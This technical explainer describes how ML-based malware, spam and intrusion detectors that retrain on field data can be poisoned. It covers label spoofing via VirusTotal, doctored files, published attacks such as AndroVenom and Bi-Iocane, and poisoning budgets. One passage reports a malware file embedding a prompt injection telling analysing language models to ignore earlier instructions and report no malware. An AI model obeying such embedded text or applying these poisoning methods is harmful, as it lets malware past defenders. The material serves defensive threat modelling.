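# Poisoning of malware and intrusion detectors through the data they retrain on

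## How detectors retrain on field data, and what poisoning means

A malware detector decides whether a file is malicious, while spam filters and intrusion detectors do the same for messages and network traffic. Analysts once wrote the rules for all three by hand, but machine learning now does much of this work. A training program takes many examples already labeled malicious or benign and fits a model to the measurable properties that distinguish the two.

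A model trained on last year's files grows less accurate as malware authors rewrite their programs and honest developers ship updates, an effect known as concept drift. Operators respond by repeatedly gathering new samples from the field, getting labels for them and retraining the model. This loop keeps the detector current, but it also lets outsiders, including malware authors, supply some of the training data. Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

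### One file's way through the loop

Security companies rarely publish their pipelines, but *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of a public equivalent, which produced a data set of 3.2 million files in six formats. Collection starts at VirusTotal, an online service where anyone can submit a file for scanning by about 70 commercial antivirus engines. Every day for 64 weeks, the team listed the files that VirusTotal had received for the first time that day. A vendor would also add files from its customers' machines and from exchange agreements with other vendors. There are too many files to read one by one. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft report of blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025.

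Next, software turns the file into numbers. Static features are properties that a program can read off a file without running it. For a Windows program, EMBER2024 records 2,568 of these, such as how often each byte value occurs, the sizes of the file's sections, the details of its digital signature and whether it contains any of 76 telltale strings or string patterns. The model uses only these numbers, so it treats two files with the same numbers identically. Running the file in a sealed test machine would reveal its behaviour, which is harder to disguise, but that takes time and an elaborate set-up. Static features are quicker and simpler to collect, but Saul and colleagues point out that attackers can manipulate them more easily.

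Each file then needs a label. The usual source, VirusTotal, returns only a count of the engines that flagged the file, for instance 34 of 72, and the user has to decide what the count means. Joyce and colleagues called a file benign if no engine flagged it in a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if five or more engines without known business ties flagged it. They discarded the rest. For Android apps, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, set the threshold at four engines and discarded apps with one to three detections. *MH-1M* (2025), another Android data set, also recommends four.

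These cut-offs are conventions, and practice has often been looser. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found that 50 of them counted a single detection as proof of malware. All but 11 of the 115 used only one snapshot of the verdicts. They then had 65 engines re-scan 14,423 files daily for over a year. More than half of the changes in verdict soon reversed, often the next day. Some engines' verdicts also changed together, so five detections may not be five independent judgments. On a small set of hand-checked files, a threshold between 2 and 15 detections worked well as long as the benign files were not obfuscated.

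The timing of labels matters as much as the threshold. EMBER2024 contains 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that received a malicious label at least 30 days later. A pipeline that labeled files on the first day would have trained on all of them as benign.

Selection decides which files go into training. Joyce and colleagues dropped near-duplicates and drew a fixed number of files each week. When human analysts supply the labels, their time limits how many files can be labeled, so operators turn to active learning, using a model or a drift score to choose which new samples an analyst will label. The simplest version picks the files the current model is least certain about, since labeling those should improve it the most. Outsiders can also try to steer this choice. Chen, Ding and Wagner use budgets such as 200 labels a month in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*.

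Joyce and colleagues trained their detector with LightGBM, a common program that builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The finished model scores each file, and the released detector flags any file that scores above a decision threshold the operator sets. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both.

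The EMBER2024 model reached a recall of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%. If a vendor's customers open a million harmless new files a day, that rate means 10,000 false alarms a day, and many uses require a rate below 0.1%. A threshold chosen on one set of files also does not always give the same false positive rate on another. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tuned a detector for a false positive rate of 0.5% and measured 3.2% on files they had held back.

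### Why operators keep retraining

An operator could keep out poisoned data by never retraining. How much the detector's performance then declines varies considerably between platforms. Chen and colleagues trained an Android detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. On Windows files, Saul and colleagues measured a smaller drop, from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year, and Joyce and colleagues found little loss over 12 weeks.

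Haque and colleagues tracked the decline over the longest period. Their LightGBM detector, trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, had an F1 score of 97% on apps from the same period, 59% on those from 2016 and 2017, and 47% on those from 2018 to 2025, with large swings from year to year. Almost all of the decline came from missed malware. The share of malicious apps that the detector missed rose from 2% to 64%, while the false positive rate fell. Users may therefore not notice that a detector is out of date, because it raises fewer false alarms.

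Retraining recovers much of this loss. Over seven years of Android apps, a detector that Chen and colleagues never updated missed 38% of malware on average. When analysts labelled 200 apps a month for retraining, the best earlier method of choosing those apps cut the miss rate to 14%, and Chen and colleagues' method cut it to 9%. Some detectors may need less retraining. Saul and colleagues combined a static model with behaviour rules written by a large language model and maintained an F1 score of 0.975 for a year without any update. Their files date from 2019 and 2020, well before the language model existed, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform on malware newer than the model.

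Some operators retrain on a fixed schedule, and others retrain when the data seem to have changed. True labels for malware arrive late, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes, so the error rate is slow to reveal a change. A drift detector needs no labels because it scores how far new samples lie from the training data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns a boundary around one batch of files, measures the proportion of the next batch that falls outside it, and signals for retraining when that proportion changes by more than a set amount.

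Berruz Chungata and colleagues classified Android malware into families with accuracy close to that of constant retraining, while training far fewer models. They tuned the classifiers on the same files they used for testing, so the accuracy figures are an upper bound. A score that measures how unfamiliar a sample is doesn't show who made the sample or why, which is its main limitation for security.

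### Poisoning, evasion and the kinds of attack

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST AI 100-2 E2025 (NIST, 2025), which sorts attacks first by when they happen. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker changes a file until the detector passes it, leaving the model unchanged. Poisoning happens during training and changes the model itself. An evading attacker has to disguise each new file, while a successful poisoner alters the verdicts of every copy of the next release, provided the poisoned samples get through labelling and selection. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, but lists documented cases against spam filters and malware services.

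Attacks also differ in purpose. An availability attack makes the detector less accurate overall. In an early example, which NIST dates to 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained many words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Such broad damage usually shows up in the standard metrics.

A targeted attack changes the detector's verdict on chosen files without lowering its overall accuracy, so accuracy metrics show little sign of the attack. The attacker may want the detector to pass a piece of malware or to flag a competitor's harmless app.

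A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the detector return the verdict the attacker wants whenever a chosen pattern of feature values, called the trigger, is present. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the files that the detector later classifies. A malware author easily meets the second condition because they write those files anyway. Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's target files that get the desired verdict. They report the effort as a poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker supplied.

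The categories of poisoning are not always distinct. Detectors that guard industrial plants often retrain on data recorded during operation, to follow slow changes in the machinery. An attacker can imitate faulty sensor readings while this data is being recorded, so that a real attack later looks normal. NIST classifies this under availability, although the result is a missed intrusion.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the injected samples are labeled correctly. In a dirty-label attack, the injected samples carry wrong labels, such as malware marked as benign. In a clean-label attack, every injected sample is labeled correctly, and the attacker manipulates only the features. NIST defines the distinction slightly differently, by whether the attacker controls the labels. It gives malware as an example where the attacker does not, because anyone can submit a file but antivirus engines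 or some other outside process label it. The two definitions give different answers when an attacker alters a file so that the engines mislabel it, since the label is wrong but the attacker did not assign it. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) calls this label spoofing.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

Lan and colleagues write poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

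$$\tilde{D} \in \arg\max_{D}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{ts}, f^{\star}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f^{\star} \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathbf{H}}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D)$$

The right-hand part describes the defender, who trains on the clean data $D_{tr}$ together with the attacker's samples $D$ and picks, from the available models $\mathbf{H}$, the model $f^{\star}$ with the smallest training error $L$. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who looks for the set $D$ that gives $f^{\star}$ the largest error $\mathcal{L}$ on the test files $D_{ts}$. The attack does not require any fault in the defender's training.

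This formulation describes an availability attack. Replacing the test set $D_{ts}$ with a single file $\mathbf{x}_t$ makes it a targeted one. The targeted version does not preserve the detector's other verdicts, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden must keep $D$ small and close to the target, or add a condition on accuracy for other files.

The formula is generous to the attacker in other ways. Solving it exactly takes knowledge of the training data and method, and attackers without that knowledge build a stand-in model and hope that the result carries over. The samples in $D$ must also exist as working files, and a list of feature values that looks ideal on paper may correspond to no program at all. Then there is the pipeline, for which Dolejš and colleagues give a formula of their own. With $D$ again standing for the attacker's samples, it comes to this:

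$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}} \cup \{(x, \ell(x)) : x \in F \cup D \text{ and } \ell(x) \neq \text{reject}\}$$

The new training set $T_{\text{new}}$ is the old one, $T_{\text{old}}$, plus every file $x$ from the ordinary feed $F$ or the attacker's batch $D$ that the defender's labelling step $\ell$ does not reject. Each added file, including those the attacker chose, gets its label from $\ell$.

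In a made-up example, a detector uses one feature, a score for how scrambled a file's contents look, and flags any file that scores above a threshold $t$. The training set holds 900 benign files, which average 2 and never score above 5, and 100 malicious files, which average 8. Six of the malicious files score between 5 and 6, and the rest score above 6. One training rule sets $t$ halfway between the two averages, at 5. Another picks the $t$ that gives the fewest mistakes on the training set, and 5 gives none.

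| Files the attacker adds | Poisoning rate | $t$ under the halfway rule | $t$ under the fewest-mistakes rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 20 malicious files at 20, labelled malicious | 2.0% | 6 | 5 |
| 7 files at 6, labelled benign | 0.7% | 5.02 | 6 |

The 20 extreme files raise the malicious average from 8 to 10, which also raises the halfway point. They don't change $t$ under the fewest-mistakes rule, because $t = 5$ already classifies them correctly. The seven files barely shift an average over 900 files, but they move $t$ to 6 under the fewest-mistakes rule, because $t = 5$ now produces seven mistakes and $t = 6$ produces six. Whenever $t$ reaches 6, recall on the original malware drops from 100% to 94%, and an attacker whose file scores 5.5 gets it through unchanged. An attacker using evasion would instead have left $t$ at 5 and modified the file until it scored low enough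 to pass.

The seven files could be malware that the labelling step got wrong, which would be a dirty-label attack, or harmless programs that someone built to look scrambled, which would be a clean-label attack. The rows in the training set are identical in both cases, so only someone who examines the files can tell which attack it was. If it was a clean-label attack, they will find that the labels are correct.

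A backdoor needs a second feature, say a header value that is 0 in practically every ordinary file. The attacker adds files that score 8, have a 1 there and are labeled benign. A model that can combine features reduces its training error by treating the 1 as a sign of a benign file, and it can leave $t$ at 5 for all other files. Tests on ordinary files, which all have a 0 for this feature, therefore give the same recall and false positive rate as before.

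## Finding where outsiders can put data into the retraining loop

A threat model for a retraining loop lists the routes by which the attacker's samples, $D$ in the formulas above, could reach the training set. For each route, it records who could use it, how much of the resulting training row they would control, and what might stop them. The easiest way to draw one up is to pick a row in the training set and trace the feature values back to whoever made the file and, separately, the label back to whoever decided it.

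A training example's features and label often come from different sources. An anonymous uploader supplies the features of a VirusTotal file, while the antivirus engines supply its label. When a user reports a message as "not spam", both may come from the spammer, who can write the message, send it to their own account and then file the report.

### Who can write to each channel

| Channel | Who can write to it | Control over features | Control over labels | Checks on the way |
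|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public file-scanning services | Anyone who uploads a file | Yes | Indirect: they can alter a file until the engines' verdicts change | Detection threshold, waiting period, removal of near-duplicates |
| Vendor telemetry | Anyone whose files reach a customer's machine, or who installs the product | Yes | Usually none | The vendor's own engines, the number of machines that hold the file |
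| User reports | Anyone with an account | Yes, if they also wrote the message | Yes | Caps on reports per account or address |
| False-positive appeals | Anyone who publishes software | Yes | They propose one | Review by an analyst |
| Analyst verdicts | Staff only, but outsiders supply the files | Yes | None, unless they deceive the analyst | The analyst's skill and time |
| Live network traffic | Anyone who can send traffic across the monitored network | Yes, for their own traffic | Often, because the detector learns recorded traffic as normal | Removal of traffic that the current detector flags |

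Public scanning services are the easiest route for an attacker. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that privileged users and subscribers to VirusTotal's data feeds can collect the files that others upload, along with the reports. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the victim's systems. VirusTotal also shows uploaders the verdicts, so they can revise a file and try again.

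Attackers can manipulate the labels of harmless files. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, held that attackers could hardly manipulate labels, because several independent engines normally decide each one. But Yang, Wang and colleagues altered 30 harmless files and raised their average number of detections on VirusTotal from 0 to 26. Their poisoning results assume that the victim collects the attacker's files. How often a real vendor would do so remains uncertain, because they did not test it.

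Attackers also have limited control over features, because modified malware must still work. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) treats only 17 of the 2,381 features in a Windows data set as safe to change. For its Android data, it allows the attacker to switch on any of 16,978 features but not to switch any off. A file made only to enter a training set is less constrained because it never has to run. An attacker can break it as long as the feature extractor can still read it.

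Telemetry is the stream of files and events that a security product sends back from customers' machines. Malware authors add data to it whenever they attack a customer, and they can also install the product themselves. Unlike a public upload page, telemetry lets the vendor count how many unrelated machines hold a file, and faking a large number of machines takes more effort than uploading a file once.

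Appeals come from software publishers who say that a detector has wrongly flagged their program. Vendors have good reason to settle these quickly because, according to AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), a single report can set off a lot of engineering and support work. An analyst reviews the appeal, which should stop plain malware. It is harder to stop a harmless program that contains a pattern the attacker wants the next model to associate with harmless files. The analyst would be right to uphold that appeal, and the file could then enter the benign training data with a label that nobody has reason to question.

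Analysts can also miss poisoned files when they label data for retraining. In Yang, Lie and Papernot's threat model, the analyst labels every inserted sample correctly but has no time to notice small changes to harmless programs. In most of their experiments, the analyst can inspect 500 files from a month's intake, which is 8% of the 6,212 files in the Windows data and 12% of the 4,103 in the Android data. The rest go unexamined, so the threat model should also include the rule that selects files for inspection.

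An attacker who sends network traffic may not have to do anything more to get it labeled normal. As with the fake sensor faults in NIST's industrial example, an anomaly-based intrusion detector often treats whatever it recorded during operation as normal unless someone removes it. Filtering out traffic that the current detector flags helps against crude attacks but leaves in anything the detector misses.

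Some common checks look only for false alarms. Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, describes testing automatically created detection rules against a collection of known benign files before using them. That should catch a rule that would block a popular program, but not a rule or model that has learned to pass malware. No vendor's collection is complete, either. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the rival company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his firm ran similar tests on incoming files and was "pretty sure we never get 100 percent" of the clean files in the world.

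The last entry in a threat model is what the attacker knows, and three papers from 2026 make different assumptions about it. Yang, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and sees only antivirus verdicts. Dolejš and colleagues assume one who has public data and roughly the same feature extractor as the defender, but not the defender's private training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot assume the attacker knows 10% of the original training files, reasoning that well-known malware and common programs are semi-public. That figure may be too low for an operator who trains largely on public feeds, since an attacker can collect from the same feeds.

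### Copied verdicts and doctored files

Outsiders have used several of these channels on a large scale. The public accounts are fairly good on what these outsiders submitted but much weaker on who they were. Harm to customers is documented, but harm to a model is an inference in every case, because none of the accounts below includes a measurement of a trained model before and after the attack.

Early tests showed that one antivirus company's false label can spread to other companies' scanners. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files, adding false detections for ten of them and uploading all 20. After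 ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files Kaspersky had falsely labeled.

It is less clear how much of this was copying. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious files, probably explained some of the detections. It did not report results for the ten unmarked files, which would have helped to separate copying from heuristics. *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), a post on rival company ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, adds that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files.

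Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that Dr.Web sent two slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and told them that the files were clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of the antivirus products did a week later. This is one executive's recollection of a test from more than three years earlier, so the numbers may not be exact. If he is right, an error can spread between engines without any vendor planting it.

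In a pipeline that counts detections, one mistaken verdict can turn into several and cross the threshold. Researchers from Kaspersky and ESET agreed on the general problem in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. They noted that Hispasec, which then ran VirusTotal, had never endorsed using it to validate samples.

Someone was already exploiting the same trust for sabotage. In March 2013, Microsoft's customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined printer code. Microsoft's antimalware research director, Dennis Batchelder, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find out why. Someone had put bad code into a legitimate file, and Microsoft had classified the altered file as malicious. The original looked so similar that the antivirus program quarantined it too. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look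 bad.

Other companies had the same problem. AVG's former chief technology officer described waves of bad samples, usually four a year for about four years, which stopped after AVG built special filters and improved its detection engine. Avast found doctored network drivers in many language versions. Kaspersky said that in November 2012 an unknown party had manipulated it into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said separately that leading vendors had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to exchange information about the attacks.

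These accounts are strong evidence that doctored files entered the industry's shared data and caused false alarms on real machines. Executives at competing companies described the problem on the record, and two of them gave dates. The accounts are weaker evidence about machine learning. Batchelder described a product that matched new files against a file it had already flagged as malicious, and the Reuters report does not show that anyone retrained a statistical model on the doctored samples. Still, as in poisoning, a false label on one file carried over to a similar, unaltered file, so a model trained on those labels could plausibly have made the same mistake.

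It is still unclear who did it. Two anonymous former employees told Reuters in August 2015 that Kaspersky had run such a campaign on and off for more than ten years, and that its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks to punish rivals for copying. Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, and Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted to amuse themselves by causing trouble for the industry. Sharov, who had little commercial reason to defend Kaspersky, also doubted the story.

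Kaspersky's 2010 test does not settle the matter either, because the company publicised it and gave the samples to journalists, whereas the alleged doctoring of printer software was secret. For an operator, who sent the doctored files matters less than how they were sent. The former employees say the files were submitted to VirusTotal anonymously, and any malware writer could have done the same.

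### Attempts aimed at training data

*ATLAS* (2020), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the incident that people cite most often as real-world poisoning of a malware model. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples of it to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had the same compile time and equivalent text strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. McAfee concluded that someone had run one original through a program that automatically rewrites code.

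Most of the resulting files would not run, but several vendors began to classify them as part of the ransomware family. MITRE writes that the samples "poisoned the dataset" that machine learning models use to identify the family. It classes the case as an incident, its term for a real-world event rather than a researchers' exercise, but gives no references and lists the actor as unknown.

The submissions and the vendors' labels are documented second-hand, but their effect on a model is only inferred. A model trained on the variants might have learned to flag other programs that had gone through the same rewriting tool, or it might have become slightly better at recognising the family. To tell these apart, a vendor would have had to train one model with the variants and one without and compare their verdicts, and MITRE reports no such test.

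Google has better evidence of intent. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Elie Bursztein (2018), who worked on protecting Gmail, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead its filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is an operator's account of attacks on its own system, and false reports on that scale are hard to explain as mistakes. They show that attackers consider the channel worth the effort, but Bursztein does not say whether any attempt shifted the filter.

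Bursztein also describes false complaints against legitimate content, so a pipeline that accepts user reports has to expect false malicious labels as well as false benign ones. For spam filters, he recommends capping the number of examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to examples from people who report a lot.

In a more recent case in MITRE's catalogue, from June 2025, Check Point Research found a malware prototype that a user in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal. The file contained written instructions for any language model analysing it to disregard earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The instructions did not work on the models Check Point tested.

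This was attempted evasion, since no training was involved. It would become a poisoning problem if an operator let a language model label samples for retraining. The author of a file could then include instructions to the model, and if the model followed them, malware would enter the training set labelled as benign. Operators who have automated their analysts' first look at a file should therefore list that step in their threat model as a label source that outsiders can influence.

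### What a poisoning budget costs

Reported poisoning rates can look tiny. Yang, Wang and colleagues collected 241,070 Windows files and trained on 70% of them, about 169,000. For each file whose verdict they wanted to change, they added up to 100 doctored samples, equal to about 0.06% of the training set.

The 0.06% figure is for one target. In their main test, Yang, Wang and colleagues attacked 60 files at once with about 6,000 poisoned samples, which they put at 3.7% of the training set (6,000 added to 169,000 would be 3.4%). The average success rates for those 60 targets therefore come from models with far more than 0.06% of their training data poisoned. They also attacked two well-known programs one at a time, and those runs better show what 100 poisoned samples can do on their own.

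Suppose a vendor trains on ten million files. If the attack needs a fixed share of the training set, such as 0.06%, the attacker has to get 6,000 files in for a single target, and a larger training set is harder to poison. If it needs a fixed number of files, such as 100, the size of the vendor's collection offers no protection, and the attacker's share drops to 0.001%.

Whether the attacker's share of the training set matters depends on how the model learns. In the previous section's made-up example, the halfway rule depended on that share, because every extra honest file dilutes an average. The fewest-mistakes rule depended on the six malicious files in the gap between scores of 5 and 6, which seven mislabelled files outnumbered. If that training set grew to ten million files in the same proportions, the gap would hold 60,000 malicious files and the attacker would need 60,001. But if the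 extra files were all of other kinds and the gap still held six malicious files, the attacker would need only seven, or 0.00007% of the training set.

Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these cases. Rare types of program should be easier to attack than popular ones because they have fewer unpoisoned neighbours in the training data. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 poisoned samples per target, but always with the same clean training set, so the number of poisoned samples and their share of the data rose together. Their results therefore can't show which mattered. An operator with ten million files who wants to test a pipeline against this attack should try both 100 samples and 6,000.

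Neither number is what the attacker has to submit, because pipelines discard a lot of what they receive. If $n$ is the number of honest files in the training set, $p$ the poisoning rate the attacker wants and $q$ the fraction of their submissions that survive collection, labelling and selection, the number they must submit is

$$s = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{n}{q}$$

If $p$ is 0.06% and every submission survives, this gives about 100 files for Yang, Wang and colleagues' training set and 6,000 for a training set of ten million. If one submission in 20 survives, the totals rise to about 2,000 and 120,000. Removing near-duplicates could lower $q$ much further for this kind of attack, because the 100 samples are light variations on a single file and the pipeline might keep only a few. The attacker could make the samples less alike, but they would then also resemble the target less.

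Making the files is easy because a program can generate variants automatically. Hiding them among other new samples may not be hard either. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, so 6,000 files would be about 1% of one day's total. Spread over a year, they would come to about 16 a day. Sending them all at once is riskier, since a sudden burst of similar files drew McAfee's attention to the ransomware variants.

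In other channels, the cost of an attack depends on how many accounts it needs. With a limit of ten reports per user, submitting 6,000 false reports takes 600 accounts. Bursztein notes that such limits have encouraged a black market in accounts and IP addresses, so attackers must pay for reports that would otherwise be free.

The total used to calculate an attacker's share of the data also differs between channels. *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail*, by Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti, reports that Gmail handled hundreds of billions of messages a week in 2016, so 0.06% of a week's mail would be at least 60 million messages. A filter that learned only from messages users had reported would have a far smaller total, and spammers could supply a large part of it. The total is smallest where analysts label the data. With the budget of 200 labels a month that Chen and colleagues used, a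 single file from an attacker makes up 0.5% of the month's new labels. That is more than eight times the 0.06% share, which takes 6,000 files in a training set of ten million.

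## Attacks that corrupt the labels, and how to check for them

A file that gets through collection and selection helps the attacker only if it also receives the label they want. Early experiments did not address this problem. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) swapped the labels on 10% and then 20% of the training files for eight kinds of model. An attacker would need write access to the training set to do this. An outsider can get a similar result by submitting files that the label source will mislabel.

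### How a small change flips a label

Antivirus engines combine several methods but still rely heavily on pattern matching. They keep a list of signatures, which are hashes or short byte sequences from known malware, and flag any file that matches one. Matching is fast and causes few false alarms, which makes the verdicts convenient to use as labels. A learned detector instead combines measurements from the whole file, so changing a few bytes shifts some byte counts slightly and leaves nearly all the other features the same.

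An attacker can exploit this difference. With $\ell$ for the labelling step, as before, and $\phi$ for the program that turns a file into features, the attacker wants an altered copy $x'$ of a file $x$ such that

$$\ell(x') \neq \ell(x) \quad \text{while} \quad \phi(x') \approx \phi(x)$$

The altered copy then enters the training set with almost the same features as the original but the opposite label. With enough such copies, the next model misclassifies the unaltered $x$.

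A label can be wrong even when the engine works correctly. Lan and colleagues point out that when someone plants a known malicious pattern in a harmless program, the engine correctly detects it. The error arises when a pipeline takes that detection to mean the whole program is malicious.

Under EMBER2024's labelling rule, an attacker has to trigger five of about 70 engines to get a harmless file labelled malicious, but has to get past all of them to get malware labelled benign, which is harder.

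### Harmless apps with malicious labels

Lan and colleagues demonstrated the easier direction on Android with an attack called AndroVenom (2025, journal version 2026). They placed a small piece of known malware inside harmless apps, where it stayed inactive and common feature extractors do not look. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each app, with none going undetected. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 harmless apps without the malware, and no engine flagged any of them.

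They had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack to avoid polluting public data. Their data set held about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, and they trained on 80% of it. They simulated the availability attack by relabeling randomly chosen benign apps as malicious. This is a fair simulation for these feature extractors because a doctored app has the same features as the original.

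The paper's introduction reports a 15% loss when 1% of the training set, or 328 apps, carries a false label, but the detailed results for the full data set show smaller losses from the same amount of poisoning. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall fell by 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and each drop was smaller than the standard deviation across ten repeated runs. At a false positive rate of 1%, no model lost more than two points. Boosted trees, the kind of model used for EMBER2024, fell from 85.2% to 83.9% recall at the 0.1% rate, and to 71.8% when 20% of the training set was poisoned. With 20% poisoned, the neural network's recall fell from 54.9% to 7.9%.

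The targeted attack needed far fewer samples. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok by adding slightly varied copies of it, labelled as malware, to the training set. At a false positive rate of 1%, five copies (0.015% of the training set) made four of the five models flag the real TikTok in every run, and the neural network flag it in 80% of runs.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what a vendor needs, the results varied much more:

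| Model | Runs in which five copies succeeded | Effect of adding more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Two random forests, with different features | 90% and 80% | 100% with ten copies |
| Neural network | 60% | Between 20% and 60%, with no clear trend |
| Boosted trees | 0% | 80% with 100 copies, 100% with 500 |
| Linear model | 0% | Still 0% with 1,000 copies |

A strict threshold protects some models, probably because a few mislabelled neighbours raise the target's score without pushing it into the narrow top range where a strict detector raises alarms. The test covered a single, very popular app, and the copies existed only as lists of feature values, so 0.015% shows what is possible but is a poor estimate of how much poisoning an attack usually needs.

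### Flipping labels in both directions

AndroVenom fails if the detector's features cover the place where the attacker hides the malware. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed that condition in Bi-Iocane (September 2026), which can also get malware labelled benign, the harder direction. They ran 13 antivirus engines on their own machines and looked for the small patterns that decided each engine's verdict. Disrupting those patterns changed the verdict from malicious to benign for 91% of malware files, averaged over the engines, and altered about nine bytes in a million. Planting the patterns in harmless files made ten of the engines flag them as malicious, for an average of 86% of files. They found no usable pattern for the other three engines.

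They then trained eight detectors that represent files in six ways, including summary statistics, raw bytes and images. The targets were 30 malware files and 30 harmless ones. With 100 doctored copies of each target in the training set, the detectors misclassified an average of 92.08% of the targets. With five copies of each, the average was 56%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues targeted two programs individually, the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus. A hundred copies were enough to fool all eight detectors about either program. Five copies fooled four detectors about WannaCry and six about the scanner. The average F1 score on clean files never fell by more than 0.15 points, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the attack. The attack's average success rates against six existing defences were still at least 82%.

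These success rates depend on how the experiment assigned labels. A file counted as benign only if all 13 engines passed it, and as malicious if even one flagged it. This rule makes it hard to get malware labeled benign, but very easy to get a benign file labeled malicious. Real pipelines usually require four or more detections before they label a file malicious.

In the VirusTotal tests, average detections for the 30 harmless files rose from 0 to 25.9, so their labels would clearly flip. For the 30 malware files, the average fell only from 52.4 to 29.4, and a file with 29 detections is still malicious under every threshold mentioned so far.

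Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate that covering about 70 engines would still change only 0.063% of a file. The main obstacle may be getting the same file past every engine. If each engine missed 91% of the altered files, independently of the others, an attacker could get about 29% of malware past all 13 engines but only one file in 760 past all 70. Engines share patterns, so the true figure is probably higher, but no one has demonstrated it. Pipelines that count VirusTotal detections face a demonstrated risk of false malicious labels, but the risk of false benign labels on well-known malware is so far only plausible.

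### How much of the damage is a moved threshold

Dolejš and colleagues (May 2026) studied how false benign labels affect a model that retrains on them. They disguised malware by adding material from harmless programs, labelled the results benign by design, and retrained a LightGBM detector once, using a reduced set of 12,500 files. The lightest disguise changed the verdict of the attacker's own stand-in model on only 2.9% of files.

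That lightest disguise nevertheless did the most damage:

| Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.597 | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.992 |
| Heaviest disguise | 6.7% | 0.700 | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.992 |
| Lightest disguise | 2.9% | 0.794 | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.992 |

The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a random malicious file above a random benign one. It barely changed, so the poisoned model still ranks files about as well as the clean one. But the threshold rose, and recall and false positives both fell. Raising the clean model's threshold would have the same effect.

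The tuning procedure probably explains the rise. Suppose an operator allows five false alarms per 1,000 benign training files, and an attacker adds 30 malware files labelled benign. If the model still gives those 30 files high scores, the tuning program counts them as false alarms and raises the threshold until nearly all pass. Other malware with similar scores then passes too, even if the model has learned nothing false from the wrong labels.

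An operator could measure how much of the lost recall comes from the threshold by lowering the poisoned model's threshold until its false positive rate is back at 3.2%, then comparing its recall with the clean model's. Dolejš and colleagues do not report that comparison. The area under the curve can't replace it, because it averages over all thresholds and would barely change if recall fell only at low false positive rates. Lan and colleagues avoid this problem in the AndroVenom results by resetting the threshold for each model to keep the false positive rate fixed.

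A moved threshold lets malware through to customers, but an operator can correct it in minutes by retuning it on files that outsiders could not have supplied. If the model itself has learned something false, the operator has to find the bad samples and retrain.

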